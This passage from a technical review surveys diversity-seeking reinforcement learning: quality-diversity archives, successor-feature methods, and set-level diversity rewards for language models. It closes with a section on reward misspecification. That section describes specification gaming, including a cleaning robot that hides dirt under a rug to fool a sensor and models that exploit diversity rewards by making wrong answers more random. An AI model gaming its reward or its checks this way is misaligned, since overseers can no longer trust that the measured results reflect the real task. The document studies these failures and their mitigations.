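Kolev and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Solo12, with these settings:

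| | Walking | Getting past a box |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded transitions | 1,244,751 | 1,404,002 |
| Share from the expert | 20% | 47% |
| Features | 12 joint positions | 6 components of body velocity |
| Target distance ℓ₀ | 6 | 4 |
| Limit ε | 4 | 1 |

In the walking task, the expert kept its body at medium height. Dual-Force also found low and high walks at the expert's speed, and the successor features formed three separate groups. In the second task, Dual-Force's policies climbed over a 0.2-metre box or went around either side. The researchers then added 0.6-metre fences. Several policies outperformed a single policy trained to imitate the expert when a fence blocked one side, but the best policies only matched it when fences blocked both sides.

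The recordings came from DOMiNiC and already contained all three body heights and all three ways past the box, so Dual-Force did not discover these behaviours. It separated them without labels, which is useful, but the resource-intensive search for variety had taken place earlier, in a simulator.

Choosing the policies also required new interaction. Kolev and colleagues ran each recalled policy 30 times in simulation and reported those that earned at least half of the expert's return. They measured return with the task reward, which they had hidden during training. They compared the results with the single imitation policy but not directly with Dual-Force's predecessor, DOI, so the experiments show that Dual-Force works without a discriminator but not how much it improves on DOI. DOI's walks ran on the real robot, but none of these policies did.

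## Archives of behaviour and the choice of features

DOMiNO and its successors train a few policies to behave differently from one another. An older family of methods, called quality-diversety, divides the possible behaviours into kinds in advance and searches for the best policy of each kind. The standard example is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015.

### One policy per cell

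The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short vector that summarizes how a policy behaves, such as the share of time each foot of a robot touches the ground. If its entries are averages over time, as here, the descriptor is a vector of successor features. The designer then divides the range of descriptors into a grid of cells. MAP-Elites fills the grid by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a policy from the archive.
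2. Change its parameters at random.
3. Run the new policy to measure its return and its descriptor.
4. Store it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a policy with a lower return.

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) gives the usual scores for an archive. Coverage is the fraction of cells that contain a policy. The quality-diversity score (QD-score) is the sum of the returns of all policies in the archive. If each of the three routes has one cell and each policy always takes the same route, a full archive has a QD-score of 1 + 0.95 + 0.7 = 2.65.

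The QD-score sums returns, but it is a set-level objective because a policy counts only if no better one occupies its cell. A set of two left policies scores 1, a set of two middle policies scores 0.95, and a set with one of each scores 1.95. The earlier check for separate scores gives 2 × 1.95 − 1 − 0.95 = 1.95, whereas it would give zero if each policy were scored separately.

Finding the best archive is a separate problem for each cell, because the best policy for a cell is the one with the highest return among those with the right descriptor, whatever the other cells contain. The designer has already decided which behaviours count as different, as when writing fixed rewards for a known set of behaviours.

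MAP-Elites sets no minimum return. It keeps the best policy it finds for each cell, even if that policy's return is low, so the right route stays in the archive even though DOMiNO would exclude it at α = 0.9. The QD-score depends on the zero point of the reward, since filling a cell with a policy with negative return lowers the score.

Policies that choose among routes at random can score well by staying just inside the border of a cell. Suppose each policy belongs to the cell of its most frequent route. The best policy in the right-route cell then goes right only slightly more than a third of the time, and earns almost 0.883 instead of the 0.7 it would earn by always going right. An archive of such borderline policies can score nearly 2.86, more than an archive of the three pure routes. Smaller cells reduce the problem, but with ten divisions per feature, two features need 100 cells and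 four need 10,000.

### Asking one policy for any average

Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic (QDAC) replaces the grid with a single policy that takes a request z, a vector of average features, as an input. For every z, Grillotti and colleagues want the policy to

maximize return subject to ‖ψ − z‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. This reverses the roles in DOMiNO, which constrains the return and maximizes the differences. With foot contacts as features, the request (0.1, 0.6) asks a two-legged robot to keep its first foot on the ground 10% of the time and its second foot 60%.

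QDAC trains a second critic alongside the usual one for return. This critic predicts ψ(s, z), the discounted average of the features that the policy will produce from state s onwards. QDAC uses this average because a foot is either on the ground or off it, so a penalty for missing z at each time step would not work. Suppose a foot touches the ground on every other step and z is 0.5. The features miss z by 0.5 at every step, but with γ = 0.99 the critic's prediction is 0.5025 just before a contact step and 0.4975 just before a step without contact, so it misses by only 0.0025.

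QDAC requires the average of ‖ψ(s, z) − z‖ over the states the policy visits to be at most δ. This is enough to meet the original constraint, because the average of ψ(s, z) over those states equals the long-run average of the features, and that average is no further from z than the individual predictions are on average. The new condition is also stricter than the original. A robot that stood on one leg for 1,000 steps and then on the other for 1,000 would have the right long-run average, but most of the critic's predictions would be far from 0.5.

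In each state the policy maximizes

(1 − λ) V(s, z) − λ ‖ψ(s, z) − z‖,

where V is the predicted return and λ is a multiplier between 0 and 1. DOMiNO learns one multiplier per policy, but QDAC trains a network to output λ for each state and request. The network learns as a classifier whose target is 1 if the predicted features miss z by more than δ, and 0 otherwise. Requests that conflict with the task, such as running backwards when the reward is for running forwards, can therefore get a higher λ than easy ones.

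Grillotti and colleagues tested QDAC on six tasks with simulated bodies, using ten seeds. Without the successor-feature critic, the policy could meet foot-contact requests only when they required each foot to be always or never on the ground. With a fixed λ, the policy met a smaller range of requests. A second version, QDAC-MB, also learns a model of the environment and trains on runs generated by that model.

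QDAC's headline result, 15% more diverse behaviours and 38% higher performance, comes from a comparison with PPGA, DCG-ME and QD-PG, which are archive methods that combine evolution and reinforcement learning. The result does not cover DOMiNO or SMERL, because diversity here means how closely a method can match requested features, and those two methods cannot be given target features. PPGA's performance score was close to QDAC's because PPGA found fewer reliable behaviours, but the ones it found performed better.

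Grillotti and colleagues include DOMiNO and SMERL in their main results only for the adaptation tests, where each method tried all its skills in a changed environment and kept the best. In an appendix, they also score the two methods on the six original tasks, using archives built from the policies each method produced throughout training.

| Change | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdles, Humanoid | up to 50 cm | QDAC-MB cleared higher hurdles than any other method |
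| Failing left-knee motor, Humanoid | 0 to 100% | PPGA did best, but QDAC still earned over 5,000 with no control of the knee |
| Gravity, Ant | 0.5 to 3 times normal | PPGA and DOMiNO did slightly better than QDAC-MB, and QDAC did not adapt |
| Friction, Walker | 0 to 5 times normal | QDAC beat DOMiNO and SMERL, but PPGA and DCG-ME did slightly better |

In a fifth test, a separate controller learned to steer Ant around a wall by choosing among skills, and QDAC's skills worked best. Overall, QDAC did well against DOMiNO and SMERL but did not beat DOMiNO everywhere. QDAC could also try far more behaviours than DOMiNO's small fixed set, an advantage when only the best attempt counts.

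The features also suited the tests. For the hurdles, Grillotti and colleagues defined skills by the height of the lower foot, an obvious choice for someone who knows in advance that the test involves hurdles.

### How a change of units changes the most diverse set

Every method so far measures difference in features that somebody chose, and even the units can matter. Suppose a robot has to stand still anywhere on an open floor, and these three policies do so equally well:

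- A stands on its right leg at the 0 m mark;
- B stands on its left leg at 0.1 m;
- C stands on its right leg at 0.4 m.

One feature is 1 when the left foot is on the ground and 0 otherwise. The other is the robot's position, which does not matter to us. We want the most diverse pair.

| Pair | Legs | Squared distance, position in metres | Squared distance, position in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
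| A and B | different | 1.01 | 101 |
| B and C | different | **1.09** | 901 |
| A and C | same | 0.16 | **1,600** |

When position is measured in metres, the most diverse pair of policies uses different legs, but in centimetres it is the pair with identical stances. The most diverse pair changes once we multiply the position by more than about 3.8. A minimum return cannot prevent this, because all three policies earn the same return. For two policies, DvD's determinant also rises with the distance between them, so a kernel on these features would rank the pairs in the same order as distance does.

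Recording the same measurement repeatedly has a similar effect. With fifteen identical position sensors, all in metres, the squared distance between A and C is 2.40, and between B and C it is 2.35. Raw observations often contain overlapping measurements, which unintentionally give some aspects of behaviour extra weight.

A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. Across these three policies, that makes the squared distances 4.8 for A and B, 7.6 for B and C, and 5.5 for A and C. The most distant pair, B and C, now uses different legs, and the units no longer matter. But A and C, which have the same stance, still count as more different than A and B. Standardizing gives features comparable weight, which is wrong if one of them is irrelevant.

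An archive's grid has the same weakness. If we divide the floor into ten positions and the stance into two, the grid has 20 cells. A robot that stands on its right leg in all ten positions fills ten cells, while one that learns both stances in a single position fills two.

DOMiNO's own test does not rule this out. Most of the diversity carried over between two sets of features, but both sets came from the same joint measurements.

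### AutoQD: comparing whole distributions

Policies can also differ in ways that matter and still have the same averages, as with the walk and the hop that had the same average torso height. AutoQD, from Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, avoids this by comparing whole occupancies instead of a few averages.

It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel on state-action pairs, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). Let X and X′ be independent draws from one policy's occupancy, and Y and Y′ from the other's. Then

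MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

The MMD² is zero only if the two occupancies are identical. Suppose one robot spends half its time crouching one unit below normal height and half its time stretching one unit above it, while another stays at normal height. If height is the only feature and σ = 1, their MMD² is (1 + e⁻²)/2 + 1 − 2e^(−1/2), or about 0.35.

An archive needs a position for each policy, not just distances between pairs. AutoQD therefore approximates the kernel with D random features,

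φᵢ(s, a) = √(2/D) cos(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where x is the state and action joined into one vector, wᵢ is a random normal vector with variance 1/σ² in each direction, and bᵢ is a random angle. Averaged over the angle, 2 cos(w·x + b) cos(w·y + b) equals cos(w·(x − y)). Averaged over w as well, it equals k(x, y). The dot product of two such feature vectors therefore approximates the kernel, and the distance between two policies' successor features approximates the MMD.

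Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that this distance is close to the true MMD with high probability, and that the chance of a given error falls exponentially as D and the number of samples grow. (The last step of their proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. An error of at most 3ε in the squared distance guarantees an error of at most √(3ε) in the distance, not 3ε/4. The approximation still converges, but the proof supports only a slower rate.)

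The theorem guarantees little at D = 100, the value used in the experiments. For a walker with 17 state variables and 6 action variables, the factor in the bound that should shrink as D grows is exp(−0.0625ε²), which is almost 1 for any useful ε. The experimental evidence is more reassuring, since changing D from 10 to 1,000 made little difference on one walking task.

A grid over 100 features would be impossible to fill, so AutoQD reduces them to four. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the policies in the archive vary most, giving more weight to policies with higher returns. It then rescales each direction so that the middle 90% of policies fall between −1 and 1. An evolutionary algorithm searches for policies to fill the grid, and AutoQD recalculates the four directions five times during the search.

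Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with five other methods on six tasks, using three seeds. The most informative baseline used the same search with hand-made descriptors, mostly foot contacts.

| Task | Descriptors | QD-score on the hand-made grid (×10⁴) | Vendi Score | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | AutoQD | 361 | 72.4 | 656 |
| Ant | hand-made | 183 | 39.5 | 988 |
| HalfCheetah | AutoQD | 30.8 | 5.3 | 903 |
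| HalfCheetah | hand-made | 24.9 | 3.4 | 2,526 |
| Walker2d | AutoQD | 18.4 | 8.4 | 1,174 |
| Walker2d | hand-made | 11.4 | 10.2 | 1,151 |

AutoQD had the highest QD-score of the six methods on every task, even though this score uses the hand-made grid that the baseline was designed to fill. This is stronger evidence for AutoQD than its Vendi Scores, which come from the same kind of random features that AutoQD uses in its search.

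The HalfCheetah results show how a QD-score can mislead. AutoQD filled 238 cells of the hand-made grid and the baseline filled 94, but the average return of AutoQD's policies was about a third of the baseline's. Many of its policies differed from one another but were slow, sliding along the ground with small, rapid leg movements.

On Walker2d, AutoQD found many ways to use the feet but missed gaits that lift the whole leg. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that the search settled early on stable movements, and that four directions then mostly captured variations of those. AutoQD's best policy on this task earned 2,278 on average, while SMERL's best earned 3,800. AutoQD's would not count as near-optimal at α = 0.9 with SMERL's best return as the reference.

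AutoQD can detect any difference between occupancies, but it does not determine which ones are relevant. For policies that each stay in one state, like those of the three standing robots, MMD² is 2 − 2k(x, y), which rises with the distance between the states. The MMD therefore ranks the pairs of robots in the same order as plain distance does, and changing metres to centimetres affects both rankings in the same way. AutoQD normalizes its observations, which removes the effect of the units but again gives each measurement similar weight.

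Someone also has to choose σ. At σ = 10, the MMD² between the robot that crouches and stretches and the one that stays still falls from 0.35 to about 0.00007. Using principal components also assumes that the features worth exploring are the ones that vary most among the policies found so far.

### Searching the codes of a pretrained model

Random changes to a neural network's parameters rarely produce useful behaviour, which limits MAP-Elites on hard tasks. Bendib and colleagues search a behavioural foundation model instead. Such a model learns a family of policies from recorded transitions without rewards, and a short code z selects one of them.

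Most of these models learn a successor measure, the discounted distribution of the states that follow a given state and action. The main version here, forward-backward (FB), trains two networks so that F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates how often state s′ will follow, relative to its share of the recordings. For a new reward, a linear regression on the model's learned features gives the code z of a suitable policy. Earlier work used this regression to extract one policy per task.

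BFM-QD, the new method, keeps the model frozen and stores codes in the archive. It changes a code at random, runs the policy that the code selects, and puts the code in the matching cell. A code has 50 numbers, while the networks that the baselines search have about 20,000 parameters.

Bendib and colleagues used 18 tasks:

| Environment | Tasks | Descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | walk or run, forwards or backwards | foot contacts |
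| Walker (4) | run forwards, run backwards, walk upright, jump | foot contacts |
| AntMaze (6) | use little energy, reach the centre, reach either of two walls with a dense or sparse reward | position or foot contacts |
| Cube (4) | use little energy, pick up a cube and place it | position of the cube, grip or wrist angles |

A sparse reward is given only for success, so it provides no guidance before then. Each run tested 200,000 candidates, and the results cover five seeds. The baselines included MAP-Elites and CMA-ME, which learns what random changes tend to help. PGA-ME adds policy gradients, and DDE-Elites learns a compressed code for the network parameters. The table compares the best baseline on each task with FB-CMA-ME, which applies CMA-ME to the model's codes.

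| Task | Best baseline's QD-score | FB-CMA-ME's QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, walk backwards | 14,326 (PGA-ME) | 13,617 |
| Walker, run forwards | 15,253 (MAP-Elites) | 15,986 |
| AntMaze, top wall, sparse | 14 (DDE-Elites) | 611 |
| AntMaze, right wall, sparse | 7 (DDE-Elites) | 498 |
| Cube, pick and place, sorted by grip | 29 (CMA-ME) | 1,073 |
| Cube, pick and place, sorted by wrist angles | 680 (PGA-ME) | 1,953 |

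The new method has little or no advantage on easy tasks but is far ahead on sparse ones. Bendib and colleagues write that every baseline collapses to nearly zero on the sparse tasks, which is too strong for the last row. The last two rows share a robot and a reward and differ only in the descriptor, yet FB-CMA-ME's score nearly doubles from one to the other. A QD-score is therefore a poor measure of variety in general, because it depends on the grid used to compute it.

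Pretraining alone does not explain the gains. One baseline started MAP-Elites from a policy trained on the same recordings, and it also failed on the hard tasks. On Cube, the best method that combined such pretraining with a compressed code for network parameters had a normalized score of 0.15, while FB-ME, the version that uses plain MAP-Elites, scored 0.58. Random codes from a trained model also covered more cells than those from an untrained one, so the variety came from what the model had learned.

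Diversity also helped to find a single good policy. Filling an archive reached a higher maximum return than searching the codes for return alone, probably because the archive kept alternatives when the search would otherwise have settled on a local optimum.

Having recordings matters more than how good the recorded behaviour is. On AntMaze, scores fell steadily as Bendib and colleagues replaced more of the random exploration with expert runs, which follow only a few good paths. Random exploration confined to one corner of the maze still gave a much higher score than CMA-ME without a model.

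Recordings from a quality-diversity search were a poor substitute. On Walker, they reduced the score from 16,471 to 5,654 because the search had refined good policies instead of visiting new states. On AntMaze, the score fell from 61 to 46, which was within the noise. The model stays frozen during the search, so the search cannot find any behaviour that the model's codes cannot produce.

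## Rewarding sets of answers from one language model

A language model is also a policy. Given a prompt, it samples an answer from its learned probabilities, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a reward. People often sample several answers to one prompt, for example to try many solutions to a maths problem and keep one that works. Since 2025, several groups have trained models by scoring each set of answers jointly for success and variety.

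DOMiNO trains several policies and usually compares their successor features. Here the set consists of independent samples from one policy, and the training program usually compares their text or meaning. Randomness is the only source of variety among these samples, whereas in the three-route task, a policy that chose at random between known routes counted as new without adding a new route.

### Two equally good answers

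Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, and the model gives the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Two samples cover both answers with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and has a single maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2.

No fixed reward for individual answers produces this maximum. If the two answers earn g₁ and g₂, the expected reward is pg₁ + (1 − p)g₂, which is linear in p. If g₁ and g₂ differ, the best policy always gives the higher-reward answer, and if they are equal, every p is equally good. The same obstacle appeared in the earlier proof for separate policies.

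Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poly-EPO* that rewarding each answer separately can work if the reward changes with the policy. In this example, we could reward each answer with the probability that the other sample differs from it, which is 1 − p for the first answer and p for the second. The expected reward is then 2p(1 − p) again, but the rewards have to be updated whenever p changes.

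When there are two answers to cover, two samples from one policy are the same at least half the time, while two separate policies could each give a different answer and always cover both.

### Multiplying success by variety

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, score a set of n attempts by

f = (average reward of the n attempts) × d,

where d measures the set's diversity and both factors lie between 0 and 1. In their experiments, d is the fraction of attempts that are distinct, or 0 if all are the same. With n = 2 and two correct answers, the expected score is exactly 2p(1 − p). Here are some sets of four:

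| Set | Average reward | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four different wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two right and two wrong, all different | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two right answers, each given twice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four different right answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product prevents a model from ignoring either success or diversity, but it sets no minimum level of success. The third and fourth sets get the same reward because halving success while doubling diversity leaves the product unchanged.

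This is a problem when there is only one right answer. Suppose the model gives it with probability p and gives one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. A set of four has a diversity of 1/2 if it contains both answers and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is (p − p⁴)/2. This is highest at p ≈ 0.63, so the best model under this objective is wrong about 37% of the time. Hamid and colleagues prove a related result, that the objective stops a successful action from gaining more probability once it is common enough. They present this as protection against collapse, and it is useful when there are other good actions to find.

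Every attempt in a set gets the same advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that attempt's probability. The advantage is the set's score minus the average score of sets from the same starting point. Training can therefore reinforce a failed attempt if it belongs to a varied and fairly successful set.

Hamid and colleagues built this into PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each round works as follows:

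1. Run eight attempts at the task.
2. Choose two evenly spaced states along each attempt, and run eight new attempts from each state.
3. Form four sets of four from the attempts at each state, and score them.
4. Use the sets' advantages to update the policy at these states, and ordinary PPO elsewhere.

This takes 8 + 16 × 8 = 136 attempts, the same budget every method gets, and requires an environment that can restart from the middle of a run. In the grid worlds, the set's advantage also covered the next five steps, because ordinary updates there could undo the exploration.

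The experiments used small networks rather than large language models. In five grid-world tasks, an agent had to reach or fetch objects, usually by following written instructions. Two attempts counted as distinct if they visited different sets of rooms. The table gives success rates in percent over three seeds. The four baselines are PPO and the simpler algorithm REINFORCE, each with and without a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the table shows only the best one for each test. In the last two columns, the agent started from unfamiliar positions.

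| Task | Before training | Best baseline | Polychromic PPO | Best baseline, new start | Polychromic PPO, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 | 73.4 | 80.2 | 41.3 | 60.6 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 22.0 | 33.4 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 | 47.8 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 38.8 | 45.2 | 28.2 | 34.3 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 82.7 | 88.7 |

Polychromic PPO did clearly better on three of the original tasks and about the same on two. It did best on all five tests with new starting positions, which is better evidence that the extra variety was useful.

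Hamid and colleagues also measured pass@k, the share of tasks that a policy solves at least once in k attempts. REINFORCE raised the average success rate but solved fewer tasks than the original policy when both had many attempts. Polychromic PPO matched or beat the original policy at almost every k. It kept solving new tasks up to about 80 attempts, while the baselines levelled off after about 20 attempts.

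In another test, a small transformer had to name triangles in graphs it could not see. Polychromic PPO produced slightly fewer valid triangles than PPO but a larger number of distinct ones.

### Giving each answer its share of the set's score

Sampling many separate sets of answers from a large language model takes a lot of compute, so Orney and colleagues sample one larger pool and form many overlapping sets from it. They give each answer the average advantage of the sets that contain it, and prove that the resulting update equals the gradient of the set objective on average, up to a constant factor.

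Suppose a pool contains four answers. Three use the same correct method, and the fourth tries a different method and fails. With sets of two and the diversity measure above, a pair of correct answers scores 0 and a mixed pair scores 1/2, so the six pairs average 1/4. The failed answer gets an advantage of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, while each correct answer gets 1/6 − 1/4 = −1/12. Training then shifts probability from the correct method to the failed one.

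Orney and colleagues want failed attempts to be able to earn a positive advantage, because a promising method may need practice before it works. However, training can then also reinforce methods that will never work. For mathematical reasoning, they use a second language model to group answers by strategy, so that rewording alone should not count as variety. They report pass@k gains of up to 20% on mathematics test sets.

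### SetPO and the marginal contribution of an answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, add diversity to the reward instead of multiplying the two. They build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

To measure diversity, SetPO uses a separate network to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with negative values set to zero. If mᵢ is the average similarity of answer i to the others, the diversity of a group S is

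D(S) = average of −log(1 + mᵢ).

The marginal contribution of answer i is what the group loses when it is removed:

sᵢ = D(S) − D(S without i).

For example, if two answers are identical and a third has no similarity to them, the average similarities are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so D = −(2/3) log 1.5 = −0.27. Without the third answer, D = −log 2 = −0.69, so the third answer contributes +0.42. Without one of the copies, D = 0, so each copy contributes −0.27. Li and colleagues prove that an answer's contribution always falls when it becomes more similar to any other answer.

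SetPO then replaces Aᵢ with Aᵢ + λsᵢ for both right and wrong answers. In the main GRPO experiments λ was only 0.05, which adds 0.021 to the unusual answer's advantage in this example. By comparison, if one of six answers is wrong, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.24 and each right answer +0.45. Diversity therefore mostly decides between answers with the same reward. If all the answers are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero, so diversity alone determines which ones training reinforces.

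Hamid, Orney and their colleagues argue that set-level training must give every answer in a set the same signal, which rules out SetPO's subtraction of a separate score for each answer. But the score subtracted for answer i, D(S without i), does not depend on that answer, and the samples are independent, so its effect on the gradient averages to zero. Giving every answer the full D(S) would therefore produce the same diversity gradient on average, though possibly with more noise.

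Li and colleagues trained models on grade-school maths problems and tested them on six sets of problems, up to the level of the AIME, a US competition for strong high-school students. They also added SetPO to GSPO and DAPO, two variants of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct, averaged over five seeds.

| Model | Training | Without SetPO | With SetPO |
|---|---|---|---|
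| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSPO | 48.4 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 51.7 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSPO | 43.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO | 44.7 | 46.7 |

SetPO therefore improved both single answers and results over many attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with SetPO also outperformed the original model at up to 256 attempts per problem.

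The evidence that the solutions use different ideas is weaker. In Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic, SetPO raised the number of problems with at least two distinct correct solutions from 351 to 415. In Li and colleagues' printed example, the model makes 63 from 54, 24, 21 and 3 in seven ways, but these are all rearrangements of two ideas, 54 + 9 and 18 + 45. In another example, two solutions to a competition problem set up the equations differently, but both then propose trying every number in turn and state the answer without doing so. A reward that checks only the final answer would accept both.

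### Determinants for prompts and answers

*Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* applies a similar method to video. It trains a language model to rewrite a user's prompt in several ways, then passes the rewrites to an existing video generator. The reward for each rewrite increases with its similarity to the user's request and with how much it raises the log-determinant of a similarity matrix.

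During training, the method compares each answer with a fixed set of example prompts rather than with the model's other samples. For a given set of examples, the reward depends only on a single answer, so by the two-answer argument it cannot make independent samples differ. The method avoids this problem by showing the model the examples during training and its own earlier prompts during use, so the samples are no longer independent. In a user study, participants rated the method's diversity 4.07 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.10 for the unmodified generator Wan2.1, and rated how well its outputs matched the prompt 4.28, compared with 3.80.

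Later work again applies determinants to groups of sampled answers. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses them to reward answers jointly instead of in competition with each other. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) credits each attempt with the determinant of the whole group divided by the determinant without that attempt. *SPIRAL* (2026) also trains on sets but uses no separate measure of diversity.

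### Maximum entropy above a quality floor

Preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people prefer, can remove variety even when people disagree about which answer is better. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows this for two answers that the original model gives equally often. If 80% of people prefer the first, the trained model's odds of giving it over the second are (0.8/0.2)^(1/β), where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the original model. At β = 0.1, a typical value, the odds are about a million to one.

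Their remedy adds a separately weighted bonus for entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y) over all answers y, which is highest when every answer is equally likely. On the hardest grade-school maths problems, a model trained this way solved 10% more than one given standard preference training, with 128 attempts per problem. Standard training did better on easy and medium problems.

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, turn the bonus into the main goal:

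maximize entropy subject to average reward ≥ R.

Like DOMiNO, this asks for answers that are good enough and then as varied as possible, but with a single policy. Here R is the average reward of a model after standard preference training. The solution is

π(y) ∝ exp(λ r(y)),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Answers with equal rewards get equal probabilities, so two equally good answers each get 1/2. In the three-route task with a floor of 0.9, λ is about 1.01 and the policy is (0.372, 0.354, 0.274). The floor again applies only to the average, so the policy can take the right route on 27% of trips.

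Entropy also doesn't measure differences in meaning. If one correct idea has nine equally good phrasings and another has only one, the maximum-entropy policy gives each phrasing a probability of 0.1, so it uses the first idea 90% of the time. Two samples then cover both ideas with probability 0.18, well below the maximum of 0.5.

In practice, Pan and colleagues trained with a fixed λ, so training doesn't check whether the policy's average reward reaches R. They measured diversity as the average of scores for vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure, and used GPT-4o to grade quality. Each cell gives diversity, then quality.

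| Model | Original | Standard preference training | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.29, 6.00 | 40.36, 6.30 | 42.90, 6.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.29, 5.32 | 41.79, 5.68 | 43.77, 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.33, 7.78 | 36.95, 7.90 | 38.72, 7.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.51, 7.67 | 38.03, 7.80 | 39.24, 7.84 |

Standard training reduced diversity in three of the four models. The new method gave higher diversity than standard training in all four, with no loss of quality. In separate maths experiments, the two methods had similar success with one attempt, but the maximum-entropy model did increasingly better than the other as the number of attempts grew, especially on harder problems.

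### When models exploit the diversity reward

A measure of diversity can be a flawed reward. In Pan and colleagues' maths experiments, entropy at first rose too far and the task reward fell sharply, because the model could improve its training objective by making wrong answers more random. Training became stable once they applied the entropy term only to correct answers.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) uses a determinant over groups of answers for the same reason as DvD. A model rewarded for average distance could produce just a few widely separated clusters. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that on hard problems a diversity reward is much easier to earn than a reward for correctness. Its method therefore caps the diversity reward and gives it only to correct answers. This prevents the model from sacrificing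 correctness for variety, but it also removes the encouragement that Orney and colleagues wanted to give promising failures.

These problems concern the diversity term, not a mistake in the task reward. Hamid, Li, Pan and their colleagues did not train on a task reward known to be flawed while measuring performance on the true goal, so their results do not show whether variety reduces over-optimization. *GARDO* (2025) comes closer by training image generators on an imperfect proxy reward. It attributes the reduction in over-optimization to selective penalties for moving away from a regularly updated reference model. Its separate diversity term increases the reward only for images that already score well.

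## What a varied set can and cannot do when the reward is wrong

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train the agent on a proxy reward they can compute instead of the true reward they want maximized. Over-optimization happens when training raises the proxy so far that the true reward falls. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that more capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward, even though the two rewards were strongly correlated in most of the cases it studied. Sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly.

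A varied set might help, because training on the proxy reward alone yields a single policy and leaves the designer no alternatives. The robot engineer in Zahavy and colleagues' 2021 paper, for example, can look at several gaits and keep the one that looks right. The reward in that example correctly specifies only part of what the engineer wants, and the engineer judges the rest by watching the robot.

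The three-route task can test a harder case. The proxy rewards are still 1.0, 0.95 and 0.7, but suppose the true values of left, middle and right are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The first three policies below are the varied set found earlier at α = 0.9.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mixture (4/11, 4/11, 3/11) | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Right (below the floor) | 0.70 | 0.90 |

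The policy from ordinary training goes left and earns 0.1. Testing all three members of the set and keeping the best one earns 0.8. Picking a member at random earns 0.49 on average, and picking the one with the highest proxy return earns 0.1 again. The set therefore helps only if whoever chooses has information that the proxy leaves out. Even then, the best route is unavailable because the proxy undervalues it enough to put it below the floor.

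The test used to choose a policy can also be flawed. It is then a second proxy, and comparing more policies makes it more likely that the winner only looks good on the test.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a case where a floor on return would admit both honest and dishonest behaviour. A robot on a five-by-five grid can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor counts the cells that look clean. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that hid the dirt had an average sensor score of 24.0 and delivered nothing to the bin, while an honest policy scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 of the four pieces of dirt. Both policies would easily clear the floor at α = 0.9.

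A diversity method might still miss the honest policy. If the features are the sensor's readings, the honest and dirt-hiding policies look almost the same, so the diversity reward does little to separate them. Honest cleaning is also harder to discover, because it takes a chain of correct steps, while hiding dirt takes a single action. Osei had to mix recordings of honest cleaning into the training data. The paper's remedy was a penalty for hiding dirt or still carrying it at the end, and the robot trained with this penalty hid nothing and delivered two pieces. Such a penalty works only for an exploit the designer already knows about.

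### When exploiting the flaw pays too well

Now raise the proxy value of the left route to 1.6 and leave everything else unchanged. The floor rises to 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44. A policy that goes left with probability x and otherwise takes the middle route qualifies if

1.6x + 0.95(1 − x) ≥ 1.44,

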